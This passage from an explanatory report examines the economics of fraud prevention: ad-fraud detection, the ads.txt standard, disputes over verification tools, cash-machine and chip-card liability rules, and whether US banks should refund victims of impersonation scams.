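| **Publishers labelled honest** | | |
| Fake clicks caught | 0% | 76% |
| Genuine clicks wrongly flagged | 0% | 25% |
| Pay per click | 0.68 | 1.05 |
| **Publishers labelled suspicious** | | |
| Fake clicks caught | 17% | 83% |
| Genuine clicks wrongly flagged | 11% | 28% |
| Pay per click | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| **Whole network** | | |
| Fake clicks | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Network's profit | 3.47 | 3.61 |

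With the weaker detector, the network doesn't check publishers labelled honest, because the detector would wrongly flag too many genuine clicks. The better detector makes checking worthwhile, but the network uses it so strictly that honest publishers lose more clicks than before. If their pay stayed at 0.68, the share of correctly labelled honest publishers who join would fall from 68% to 50%. The network raises their pay, so the share rises to 77% instead.

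The higher pay also encourages cheating. Under the same strict settings, the old pay would result in 0.07 fake clicks instead of 0.12. The network accepts the extra fraud because losing honest publishers would cost it more.

Stricter detection and higher pay can also occur together when fake clicks become cheaper to produce, because the network tightens its detector and may then have to compensate honest publishers for the additional false alarms. In the model, cheaper fraud also makes the detector less accurate, much as better voice generators make voice detectors less accurate.

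Chen and colleagues relied partly on simulations to show that better detection can raise pay, but with other values it lowers pay. The values in the examples don't come from a real advertising network, so the results don't show which outcome is more usual. The main findings still hold when advertisers overestimate or underestimate the value of the traffic. But overestimates increase the network's profit, which gives it a reason to leave advertisers with too favourable an impression. In George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug*, Chen advises advertisers to check a network's reports with independent tools.

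### Why removing cheats can fail

The model also gives a reason to doubt laws that aim to reduce the number of dishonest publishers. With fewer of them, the network may make its detector less strict, and those who remain may then cheat more.

In a hypothetical example, 100 dishonest publishers are each paid 1.05 per click, and the detector catches 76% of fake clicks. With the penalty and costs from the examples above, the formula gives 0.21 units of fraud per publisher, or 21 in total. If a law removes half of the publishers and the network leaves its detector alone, fraud halves. If the network instead responds by catching only 50% of fake clicks, each remaining publisher produces 0.50 units, and the total rises to 25.

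Chen and colleagues found that such laws can also reduce the network's profit. Dishonest publishers in the model have genuine visitors as well, so removing those publishers loses the network some real business.

Banks could react in a similar way. If police arrested many mule recruiters, each payment would be less likely to be fraudulent, and a bank following the threshold rule described earlier would stop fewer payments. A regulator could prevent this by requiring banks to maintain their fraud checks after the arrests.

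### Where the comparison with impersonation breaks down

An advertising network has a contract with the cheat and holds the money, so it can decide how much to pay, when to pay and what evidence it needs first. In APP fraud, the offender has no contract with the victim's bank and can move the money soon after the victim sends it. Edelman's 71% therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of delaying bank transfers. An honest customer may also lose more than interest from a delay, for example if a house purchase falls through.

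The position of a bank with a mule account is closer to that of the network. The bank has a contract with the account holder and could freeze incoming money while it investigates. But the offender may have used a false identity or recruited someone else to open the account, so closing it may punish the wrong person or nobody.

A social media platform has a contract with the people who place fake celebrity adverts, but they pay the platform and collect from victims elsewhere, so the platform has none of their earnings to withhold. To copy Edelman's method, it would have to take a deposit from new advertisers and keep it if their adverts turned out to be fraudulent. The deposit would need to be large compared with what a scam can earn before anyone reports it.

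Victims of impersonation also can't protect themselves by paying less, as advertisers can. An advertiser buys thousands of clicks, sees how many lead to sales and adjusts its bids. Someone who gets a single call from a supposed grandson has no comparable data. An ad network loses revenue when advertisers lower their bids, but a telephone company loses little when a caller defrauds one of its customers, unless the law makes it share the loss. Competition would help only if customers knew which companies blocked the most fraud and were willing to switch.

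Fake clicks are also far more common than fraudulent calls. An industry group cited by Wilbur and Zhu estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in late 2007 may have been fraudulent. At that rate, if a detector caught 90% of fake clicks and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. In the earlier example of a million telephone calls, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alarms were correct.

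False alarms also do less harm with clicks than with bank payments. Daswani and colleagues explain that when a network rejects a click, it still sends the visitor to the advertiser's site but doesn't charge the advertiser. A genuine customer can carry on shopping, and a fraudster doesn't learn that the click was rejected. If the click was genuine, the publisher loses a few cents. A bank that stops a genuine payment can't hide the mistake from the customer, who may be paying in a shop or completing a house purchase.

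## What reduced ad fraud in practice, and what did not?

Since 2005, advertisers, ad networks and prosecutors have tried many ways to reduce ad fraud, including refunds and prison sentences. Hardly anyone measured fraud before and after these efforts, so most of the evidence about what worked is indirect.

### The 2006 settlement and Google's filters

In February 2005, the American gift shop Lane's Gifts and Collectibles and the firm Caulfield Investigations sued Google, Yahoo and others for charging for clicks that didn't come from consumers (Boulton, *Gift Shop Takes Google For $90M*, 2006). Google agreed to settle for $90 million and proposed to let advertisers apply for credits for clicks they thought were invalid (Search Engine Watch, *Google Agrees To $90 Million Settlement In Class Action Lawsuit*, 2006). Google would therefore bear the cost of invalid clicks only when advertisers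 noticed them and applied.

The settlement also gave an outside expert, New York University professor Alexander Tuzhilin, access to Google's detection methods, which few outsiders had seen, according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*. In *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin called the company's efforts "reasonable" but also described weaknesses. Google had three filters when it began charging by the click in February 2002, and it added no more for about a year and a half. Until March 2005, it also charged advertisers for both clicks when someone double-clicked on an advert, although the second click showed no new interest.

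Double-clicks are easy to detect, so Google could stop charging for them without any advance in detection. Managers discussed the change because it would noticeably reduce revenue, and Tuzhilin couldn't see why it took so long. Google made the decision a month after the lawsuit but was already considering it that winter, so the lawsuit may not have been the cause. Advertisers stopped paying for a whole class of worthless clicks, but many people double-clicked out of innocent habit, so the change reduced overcharging more than fraud.

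Tuzhilin could not calculate the filters' true-positive or false-positive rates because Google didn't know which clicks were invalid, so he relied on indirect signs. Older filters had already caught 97% to 98% of the clicks that a new filter flagged. That could mean that little fraud was getting through, or that the new filter detected the same patterns as the old ones. Complaints from advertisers had also risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had hardly changed. Google might have become better at filtering or less willing to give refunds. Tuzhilin dismissed the second explanation because he had watched the staff at work and found them careful. He admitted that the evidence as a whole would not satisfy him as a scientist.

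Google (2006) said it removed the "vast majority" of invalid clicks before billing and investigated any others that advertisers reported. Tuzhilin found that refunds after complaints were tiny compared with the revenue Google gave up through filtering. Refunds therefore directly saved advertisers much less than filters did, although having to pay them gave Google a reason to filter well. He thought Google had a stronger reason, because losing advertisers' trust would cost it far more than the fake clicks brought in.

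Refunds also made filtering mistakes tolerable. Google usually improved its filters only after an attack got past them, and Tuzhilin accepted this because Google could credit the advertisers afterwards. He wrote that the same approach would be unacceptable if the damage were irreversible. Impersonation fraud is closer to that case, because the money may leave a mule account before anyone knows a detector has failed.

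### Paying only for sales

If advertisers pay only when a customer buys something, bots that only click on ads earn nothing. Affiliate marketing works this way, and merchants considered it almost immune to fraud. *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing* (Edelman and Brandi, 2014) describes how dishonest affiliates responded by claiming commission on sales that would have happened anyway.

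The best-known method is cookie-stuffing. When a visitor follows a partner's link to a shop, the shop's website leaves a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser that records who sent them. A cheat makes the browser collect this cookie without the visitor clicking anything. If the visitor later buys something from the shop, the cheat gets the commission.

Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning were the two highest-paid affiliates of the auction site eBay. Hogan received more than $15 million in 2006 and 2007, and Dunning received more than $5 million. Prosecutors charged both with cookie-stuffing, and both pleaded guilty. Hogan had avoided places where he thought eBay's investigators worked, and had targeted each internet address only once so that repeated tests would find nothing.

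Cookie-stuffing can be harder for a merchant to notice than fake clicks. An advertiser who pays for fake clicks sees many visitors but few sales, whereas Hogan's visitors bought things. He ranked first among eBay's partners by the measure eBay used to reward them.

Other cheats collected commission on cancelled orders that still counted as sales. The brothers Andrew and Allen Chiu placed about 4,000 orders with the retailer Nordstrom through a site that shares its commission with shoppers. Nordstrom had banned them and cancelled the orders, worth $23.7 million, but still paid about $2 million in commission. The brothers received $1.1 million of that and were later sentenced to two years in prison.

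In early 2012, Edelman and Brandi used software that imitated shoppers to look for affiliate fraud against 4,523 merchants. They found 4,815 dishonest affiliates targeting 2,446 of the merchants (54%). The searches were brief and must have missed some fraud, but the count also includes practices that some merchants tolerate, such as registering misspelt versions of a shop's web address. Nobody had made a similar count for pay-per-click advertising, so it is unclear whether paying by the sale reduced fraud overall or only changed its form.

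Merchants bore the cost of the fraud, while the networks that tracked sales for them often gained. In one of Edelman and Brandi's examples, a network charges 30% of commissions for tracking and 20% for managing the programme, so it earns 50 cents from every extra dollar of commission, fraudulent or not. An outside manager charging 20% earns only 20 cents. Edelman and Brandi found that outside specialists were best at excluding clear cheats, but merchants' own staff were better at excluding affiliates whose methods fell into a grey area. Networks could still lose business over fraud, as when eBay ended a seven-year relationship with its network, Commission Junction, after discovering the cheating.

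### A public list of authorised sellers

By the mid-2010s, software sold much online advertising in auctions lasting a fraction of a second. Advertisers bid for impressions (single displays of an advert) but had no good way to check which website they were buying space on. In domain spoofing, a seller claims to offer space on a well-known site but shows the advert on a worthless one, or nowhere.

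Sixteen publishers, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, compared their own records with those of the platforms advertisers use to buy space. According to Digiday's *Study*, they found that advertisers were spending $3.5 million a day on fake video space sold in the publishers' names. In the worst case, only one in 400 video impressions on offer was genuine.

The IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical body, introduced a remedy called ads.txt in May 2017. A publisher puts a text file at a fixed address on its website, listing the exchanges and accounts that may sell its ad space. A buyer checks the seller against the list and rejects the offer if the seller isn't on it. The check doesn't depend on whether a visitor seems human, so a more convincing bot doesn't help an unlisted seller.

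Publishing an ads.txt file costs very little, but the file is useless if buyers ignore it. Google announced in 2017 that several of its ad products would filter by ads.txt. Around the same time, Digiday's *'It can be good to have a big stick'* reported that adoption in one count of publishers had jumped to 44% in about six weeks. Digiday also reported that prices for space on premium sites rose, so advertisers bore some of the cost.

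The best independent evidence comes from *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard*, by Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, who tracked popular websites from January 2018 to April 2019. By the end, 62% of the sites that sold space through these auctions had adopted ads.txt. They also traced the chain of companies behind each advert to check whether the site's list included the sellers. The share of publishers whose observed sales were all authorised rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% a year later.

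These figures measure compliance. Bashir and colleagues say they could not measure fraud. They found that only 59% of the publishers whose space passed through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file, so a fraudster could still pose as one of the others. More than half of the distinct seller names in the files were unusable, often because of spelling mistakes.

Pixalate's *Ads.txt adoption* (2018) reports that sites with an ads.txt file typically had less fraud than sites without one. This is weak evidence that the file reduced fraud, because careful publishers are more likely both to adopt it and to avoid bad traffic. Pixalate also sells fraud measurement. The 16 publishers discussed repeating their study to see whether ads.txt had helped, which would have been a better test, but they had not set a date.

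A listed seller can also misdescribe what it is selling. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* describes large exchanges serving adverts on sites owned by the newspaper group Gannett when bidders were given the wrong page address.

### Methbot, 3ve and the FBI

The industry learned about Methbot, a Russian operation that used bots and domain spoofing, in late 2016. The publicity didn't deter the people behind 3ve, who used the same technique. A Google manager estimated that 3ve produced 1% to 2% of all requests for bids while it was active, according to AdExchanger's *How Ads.txt Took Down 3ve, As The FBI Took Down Its Creators*. 3ve kept running while the FBI built a case, and the arrests came more than a year after the launch of ads.txt.

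By early 2018, ads.txt could have prevented 80% of 3ve's bid requests, according to an analysis by Google and White Ops. Both had an interest in the result, since Google had helped develop ads.txt and White Ops sells bot detection. The figure is also an estimate that assumes buyers checked ads.txt files, not a measured fall in fraud. But 3ve's operators then began imitating smaller sites that had no ads.txt file, which is consistent with the estimate. Some evidence suggests they also moved to mobile apps, where ads.txt didn't yet work.

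This is a problem for any check that only some targets use. The earlier formula for the share of attempts a check blocks assumes offenders choose targets without knowing which are protected. But ads.txt files are public, so 3ve's operators could look for sites without one. If half of all sites have a perfect check but offenders send 80% of their attempts to the other half, the check blocks 20% of attempts instead of 50%.

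The FBI's action stopped the people running 3ve, which the list had not done. But eliminating all of 3ve's bid requests would remove at most 2% of the total, and Methbot's exposure had already shown that others could copy the technique. Legal action was also rare. Edelman and Brandi knew of only a dozen affiliate-fraud disputes large enough to lead to it, or about one for every 400 of the 4,815 dishonest affiliates they found in two months. The two counts cover different periods, but small-scale cheats probably had little reason to fear a court.

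### Certified tools that missed obvious bots

Advertisers also pay verification companies to keep their adverts away from bots. Industry bodies set standards for this work. The Media Rating Council accredits companies' methods for filtering invalid traffic, and the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) certifies firms that meet its anti-fraud standards. Digiday reported that TAG would certify publishers only if they used ads.txt, which gave publishers another reason to adopt it.

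In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* tested how well such filters worked, using more than seven years of records from three harmless bots that visit websites for purposes such as research and security. Some of the bots identify themselves as bots with a name that has been on the industry's own list since 2013. Adalytics found that the bots had still received adverts from thousands of brands, including the US Navy, whose adverts contained code referring to a bot-avoidance service from the verification company DoubleVerify.

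A tool from another verification company, Integral Ad Science, labelled 17% of declared bots and 77% of undeclared ones as human. It sometimes identified a bot correctly, but the bot was still served an advert. AdExchanger consulted more than a dozen people in the industry for *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?*, and all agreed that such bots are among the easiest to spot.

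The dispute is mostly about whether advertisers paid for these adverts. Adalytics says invoices from some clients suggest they did. DoubleVerify's *Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings "inaccurate and misleading", and DoubleVerify sued. The company says it filters out 99% of ordinary bot traffic before the auction and removes the rest from the bill afterwards. It alerts customers to malicious bots, and they have to seek a refund from the publisher. According to MediaPost, the Media Rating Council found that Adalytics had misunderstood the industry's practice of filtering after an advert appears.

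In April 2026, a federal judge in Maryland let most of DoubleVerify's disparagement claims against Adalytics proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The legal commentary *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026) notes that the judge found some allegations sufficient but not "overly compelling". Adalytics competes with DoubleVerify, so it isn't a neutral auditor. Its test is good evidence that pre-auction filters let obvious bots through, but it can't show how much money advertisers lost, and Adalytics makes no claim about the total.

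Simple rules could have prevented some of these cases. One publisher, the Arena Group, showed no adverts when Adalytics visited its sites with a browser that identified itself as a bot. It said that bots make up 25% to 30% of its traffic and that advertising to them would betray its customers' trust.

Newer anti-fraud programs rely more on outside checks. BidSwitch, which connects more than 200 advertising platforms, now offers its suppliers free audits by Adalytics, according to *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (Rijo, 2026). The audits are voluntary, so the suppliers most likely to fail them can decline.

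Pixalate has begun publishing a warning label for apps and websites with repeated refund disputes, as Rijo reported in *Pixalate flags apps and sites hit by ad fraud clawbacks* (2026). An exchange normally sees only the disputes filed with itself, so a seller with a bad record on one exchange can look clean on another. The label combines disputes from different exchanges and is removed after 12 months without a new one. It can't warn buyers about a fraudster who has just opened a new site. Pixalate doesn't publish the thresholds it uses, and it isn't clear whether a dispute counts if the buyer never gets a refund.

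### Why estimates of the total differ so much

George Mason University puts ad fraud at more than 20% of global spending on online advertising, which would be about $136 billion in 2025. The World Federation of Advertisers had predicted more than $50 billion for the same year. Juniper Research estimated in 2019 that losses were $51 million a day, or about $19 billion a year, and predicted they would reach $100 billion a year by 2023.

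Some of the disagreement is about what to count. A search engine's bot isn't committing fraud, and a bot that visits a website without receiving an advert costs advertisers nothing. Fraud that a network catches before billing is an attempt that causes advertisers no loss. Some frauds, such as charging for adverts that never appeared, involve no bots.

Even with an agreed definition, nobody has a reliable way to tell which clicks are genuine. Tuzhilin concluded that true rates of invalid clicks are impossible to measure because validity depends on the clicker's intent, and he called published figures "guesstimates".

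Companies that sell anti-fraud tools have the most data, but their estimates of fraud are weak evidence. High estimates help them find customers, and those customers may not be typical advertisers. Their tools' errors also distort the estimates. If 2% of visits are fraudulent, and a tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of genuine visits, it will flag 6.7% of all visits, more than three times the true rate. A tool that misses most disguised bots could instead underestimate fraud.

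### Did fraud fall, or move?

Nobody can say whether overall ad fraud has fallen, because there is no reliable total. MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) says that fraud on mobile devices has "exploded", and advertising executives want Apple, Google and other app-store owners to do more. This is the industry's own account, but it suggests at least that the problem hasn't gone away.

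Ads.txt probably did more against domain spoofing than better filters could have. It blocked false claims about which site was selling the ad space, so 3ve's operators had to change their methods. The evidence for the other measures is weaker. Paying per sale made fake clicks worthless but created a new fraud that looked like successful advertising. Prosecutions removed a few large offenders. Filters removed most of the invalid clicks that Google identified, but they didn't protect advertisers from charges that Google had chosen to allow.

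Moving fraud elsewhere can still reduce what it earns. Advertisers bid more for space on famous sites, so 3ve's operators presumably made less per advert when they had to imitate obscure ones. Signed bank adverts could similarly stop a scammer from posing as a bank, but he wouldn't necessarily earn less. He could instead invent a trading company, which couldn't be checked against a genuine one.

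## What happened when card and cash-machine fraud was charged to the banks?

How much a bank spends on preventing fraud depends on what fraud costs the bank, which may be far less than it costs the victims. Suppose that a control costs £1 million and prevents £3 million of losses. A bank that bears 20% of losses saves £0.6 million and declines the control. A bank that bears 50% saves £1.5 million and buys it. If λ is the bank's share of losses, B the losses that the control prevents and C its cost, the bank buys when

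λB > C.

With these figures, its share has to be more than a third.

A bank must bear a larger share of losses before it will pay for a less effective control. If better fakes halve the losses that a detector prevents, to £1.5 million, the bank will pay for it only if it bears more than two-thirds of losses. If the detector prevents less than its £1 million cost, even a fully liable bank will drop it, and is right to, though the bank still has a reason to try other precautions.

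### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, the cybersecurity researcher Tyler Moore argues that for most online fraud this is the bank. A company that gets a fake invoice may never have seen one, while its bank has dealt with such frauds for years and can look for odd patterns across many customers' payments. Moore is less sure that firms such as Western Union are the least-cost avoiders, because they often can't tell what a transfer is for.

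The principle is harder to apply when both the bank and the customer can take precautions. In 1980, the economist Steven Shavell compared the main liability rules for such cases. Under strict liability, the bank pays for every fraud, however careful it has been. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose fraud would cost £5 million if nobody tried to prevent it. The bank spends £1 million on a control that prevents £3 million of that loss. Customers can prevent another £1 million by calling back before they pay, which costs them £0.5 million in time and trouble.

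| Rule | Bank spends | Customers spend | Remaining fraud | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear every loss | £0 | £0.5m | £4m | £4.5m |
| Strict liability with full refunds | £1m | £0 | £2m | £3m |
| Negligence | £1m | £0.5m | £1m | £2.5m |
| Strict liability, but no refund for careless customers | £1m | £0.5m | £1m | £2.5m |

Full refunds create moral hazard, meaning people take less care because someone else bears the loss. A negligence rule does better here because the bank buys the control to avoid liability, and customers call back to verify the caller because they bear the losses from any remaining fraud.

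However, the table assumes that courts know how much care a bank should take. A standard based on last year's voice clones may already be out of date, and a bank that meets it has no reason to do more. Under strict liability, the bank chooses its own precautions and has to count fraud losses when it decides how fast to send payments or how easily people can open accounts.

Moral hazard matters less if customers can do little to prevent fraud. If their care prevented only £0.4 million of fraud, it wouldn't be worth the £0.5 million it costs, and all three rules that make the bank liable would cost £3 million. Better cloned voices reduce how much fraud customers can prevent by listening carefully, but not how much they can prevent by calling back.

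### Cash machines in America and Britain

American and British banks once ran similar cash machines under opposite rules. In New York, Dorothy Judd disputed several withdrawals from her Citibank account, but the bank insisted that she must have made them. The judge ruled that treating the bank's system as infallible placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer had committed fraud, as the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explained in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993).

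British banks told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security* (1994) describes a policeman who disputed six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception, and the court convicted him, although the bank had never properly investigated the withdrawals or the 150 to 200 others its customers were disputing. He later won his appeal.

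In June 1992, a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During a lawsuit by hundreds of customers, the official figure rose in stages to one transaction in 34,000, about 44 times the original rate. Anderson guessed that the true rate was about one in 10,000. He also thought that when banks denied every error, they encouraged their staff to steal, since nobody would investigate the complaints.

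False refund claims cost the average bank in the United States only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers predicted that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of them.

American banks were liable for fraud but spent less on security than British banks, although the simple model predicts that liable banks will spend more. British banks bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. In riskier areas such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks used cameras, which could show who had made a withdrawal. Anderson concluded that British banks wanted the hardware mainly so that they could point to it in disputes. He adds in *Why Information Security is Hard* that American banks suffered much less fraud because they spent their money more effectively. In *Security Economics*, he recalls being puzzled by this until the economist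 Hal Varian suggested that it was moral hazard, with British banks becoming careless because the law protected them.

The size of the difference is uncertain because Anderson was an expert adviser to the customers suing the British banks, and the banks kept no central record of complaints. His account is better evidence of how liability changes what a bank buys than of how much fraud liability prevents.

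The cash-machine evidence also applies only partly to impersonation fraud. Banks could use a photograph to check whether a customer had made a disputed withdrawal. In APP fraud, everyone agrees that the customer made the payment, and the dispute is over whether someone deceived the customer into making it. A dishonest customer could send money to an accomplice and claim to be a victim, so false claims might cost banks far more than $15,000 a year.

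### The chip liability shift of 2015

Card fraud is a second test, with better figures. American law limits a customer's loss to $50 if they promptly report that someone has gained access to their account, according to *Banks’ responsibility for scams*, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A separate law sets the same limit for credit cards. The bank doesn't necessarily bear the rest, because it can reverse the payment through a chargeback and recover the money from the merchant.

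For years, American card issuers bore most losses from counterfeit cards, which criminals made by copying the magnetic stripe. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each purchase, but only if the shop has a terminal that reads it. Shops had little reason to buy these terminals while issuers paid for the fraud, so issuers stood to gain little from paying for chips.

In 2011 and 2012, the card networks announced that from October 2015 a merchant without a chip terminal would bear the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card. The Kansas City Fed explains that the issuer would still pay if both the issuer and the merchant had adopted chips, or if neither had. If only one had adopted them, the other therefore bore the loss. Cooper and Zywicki point out in *Chips, PINs, and the Law and Economics of Payment Card Fraud* that no government required this. The networks could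 do it because their rules already bound both issuers and merchants.

*Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, by Gerdes, Greene and Liu, gives figures for the year of the shift and the year after.

| US card payments | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% | |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.05bn | $2.62bn | −14% |
| All in-person fraud | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | −21% |
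| Remote fraud, mostly online or by telephone | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | +35% |
| All card fraud | $7.07bn | $7.48bn | +6% |
| Fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 | −1% |

Chip adoption rose sharply just as the new rule took effect, and the threat of liability almost certainly sped it up. Counterfeit fraud fell, but total fraud didn't.

It's less clear how many criminals moved online. Judging by the figures, remote card spending grew by about 11%, which alone would have raised remote fraud to about $3.8 billion. The actual total was about $0.8 billion higher, roughly the amount by which in-person fraud fell, which is consistent with almost complete displacement. But remote fraud on debit cards had already risen from $9.87 to $16.31 per $10,000 between 2012 and 2015, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Gerdes and colleagues warn against inferring much from two years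 of data.

American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that Visa and Mastercard deny that chips caused the rise in online fraud. Visa said that fraud at merchants with chip terminals had fallen by 58% in the year to December 2016. This doesn't rule out displacement, because more than half of American merchant locations still had no chip terminal, and criminals could use counterfeit cards there instead.

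The chip shift may still have helped overall. In a separate survey of banks, fraud per dollar on cards and at cash machines rose by about a third between 2012 and 2015, so a flat rate in 2016 could itself have been an improvement.

### Who pays for debit-card fraud now?

Merchants bore a significantly higher share of fraud losses after the shift, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). Debit card data covering a longer period show the same trend. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* gives total fraud on large banks' debit cards and the share that each party absorbed, from which the losses per $10,000 of spending can be calculated.

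| Who bore the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Card issuers | $4.66 | $4.99 |
| Merchants | $2.99 | $8.80 |
| Cardholders | $0.14 | $3.84 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.63 |

Fraud more than doubled relative to spending, but the issuers' own losses hardly rose. This fits the theory that fraud grows where the party best able to stop it doesn't pay for it. Another explanation is that shopping moved online, where merchants bear most fraud losses. Remote payments rose from under 10% of debit transactions in 2009 to 34% in 2023. The increase for cardholders is more surprising, given the legal limits on their losses. It was especially large for prepaid cards, on which cardholders bore 56% of losses in 2023.

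Moore compares a wider range of crimes, using complaints to the FBI. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which intermediaries are usually liable and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually aren't. But victims whose banks have refunded them have little reason to complain to the FBI. The bureau recorded only $174 million of card and cheque fraud in 2023, while Gerdes and colleagues found $7.5 billion of card fraud in 2016. Most of the gap Moore found may therefore exist because refunded victims are less likely to report their losses.

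The trend in his figures is more informative. Reported losses fell by 31% between 2021 and 2023 where intermediaries were liable and rose by 72% where they weren't. But investment fraud accounts for about two-thirds of the rise, and it may have grown for other reasons, such as the spread of cryptocurrency.

### The payments that the law leaves out

These protections generally don't help an American whom a criminal tricks into making a payment, even with a cloned voice, because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only unauthorised transfers. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) notes that AI takes away the last check most people rely on, a familiar voice, but the account holder still bears the loss.

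Moore describes how the distinction affected him. In April 2024, he received a PayPal request for $789.99 and paid it after misunderstanding a text message from his wife. When he reported the fraud the next evening, PayPal closed the case after 18 minutes, saying it had found "no unauthorized use". The money didn't leave his bank for more than a day after that, but PayPal never suggested in its messages that he ask the bank to stop the payment. Neither firm refunded him. PayPal had no financial reason to warn him, even though doing so would have cost it almost nothing.

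### New York against Citibank and Zelle

Congress has left the gap open, but New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has tried to narrow it in court. She sued Citibank in 2024 over wire transfers that criminals had ordered online from customers' accounts. Courts have usually judged such transfers under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law adopted by the states. The test under Article 4A is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith, which is close to a negligence rule. James wants to apply the Electronic Fund Transfer Act instead. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) describes that act as more demanding.

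Citibank argues that the Act excludes wire transfers. In January 2025, a federal judge, Paul Oetken, let the main claim proceed. He reasoned that Congress had wanted to protect consumers from frauds involving technology they may not understand, and that banks were better placed to bear the risk (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams*, 2025). Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the appeal judges seemed more receptive to Citibank at a hearing in April 2026. They had not ruled by early May (Cozen O'Connor, *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026). Even if New York wins, the ruling will mainly help victims of unauthorised fraud, because criminals ordered the disputed transfers.

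James's case against Zelle is closer to APP fraud. Zelle is a network for sending money quickly between bank accounts, and seven large American banks own its operator, Early Warning Services. Fortune (2025) reported that the CFPB dropped a similar case in 2025 after the Trump administration halted most of the bureau's work, and that James sued that August. She alleges that Zelle left out critical safety features, allowing criminals to steal more than $1 billion.

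In July 2026, Justice Phaedra Perry-Bond denied nearly all of the operator's motion to dismiss the case. She found that James had adequately alleged that the operator pursued growth "at the expense of consumer safety", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Says Zelle Must Face New York AG’s Suit Over ‘Rampant’ Fraud* (2026), which also reports that Zelle will appeal. The ruling addressed whether the claims were legally sufficient, not whether they were true, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *New York court refuses to dismiss attorney general's sweeping fraud case* (2026) stresses.

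Victims who sue their banks have had mixed results. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost $390,000 to a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill. PNC says it had no obligation to step in, but a state judge has let his lawsuit go forward (Place 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*). A federal judge in New York threw out a Texan's claim that Citibank had ignored warning signs while a romance scam took nearly $4 million from his family trusts (Law360, *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*). Until higher courts settle the question, a bank can't easily predict what ignoring a suspicious payment will cost it, which weakens any incentive the lawsuits create to stop such payments.

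### Should banks pay when the customer was tricked?

Banks say they neither start these scams nor control the services where the scams begin. Zelle argues that James's approach would offer criminals "guaranteed payouts" and invite more scams. Refunds might also make customers less careful, as in Shavell's analysis.

Banks also warn that liability would make payments worse for everyone. In the Citibank case, the American Bankers Association and other groups told the appeal court that banks might limit online wire transfers, charge more for them or stop offering them (ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025)). Banks have an obvious interest in saying so, but the threshold rule described at the start also suggests that liability would disrupt more genuine payments. If stopping a genuine payment costs a bank $10, a bank that bears 20%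 of the loss on a $2,000 payment stops it when the probability of fraud exceeds 2.4%, while a bank that bears the whole loss stops it at 0.5%. Of payments with a 0.5% probability of fraud, 199 in every 200 are genuine, and the $10 doesn't include customers' losses from the delay.

Consumer advocates reply that banks choose how fast payments move, which warnings to show and whose accounts to open, while a frightened customer sees only a single payment and caller. They also point out that refunds spread losses that could otherwise ruin a victim. Moore adds that a bank can be the right party to pay for a loss even when the customer was at fault, if the bank could have prevented it more cheaply.

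Refunds look affordable on Zelle's own figures. Its operator says that fraud and scams make up 0.02% of transactions, according to Payment Expert's *Zelle's 1bn fraud lawsuit proceeds* (2026). Refunding every victim would cost two cents per $100 sent if the average fraud were the same size as the average payment, or ten cents if it were five times as large. It is unknown how much these figures would rise once customers knew they could get refunds, as some would make false claims and others would be less careful.

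The advocates' case is strongest for precautions that only banks can take, such as delaying payments and closing mule accounts, and weaker for frauds that a customer could have exposed with one call to the bank's published number. A rule that refunds victims unless they were seriously careless would take account of both, but someone would have to decide whether it was careless to trust a caller who sounded exactly like the victim's son.

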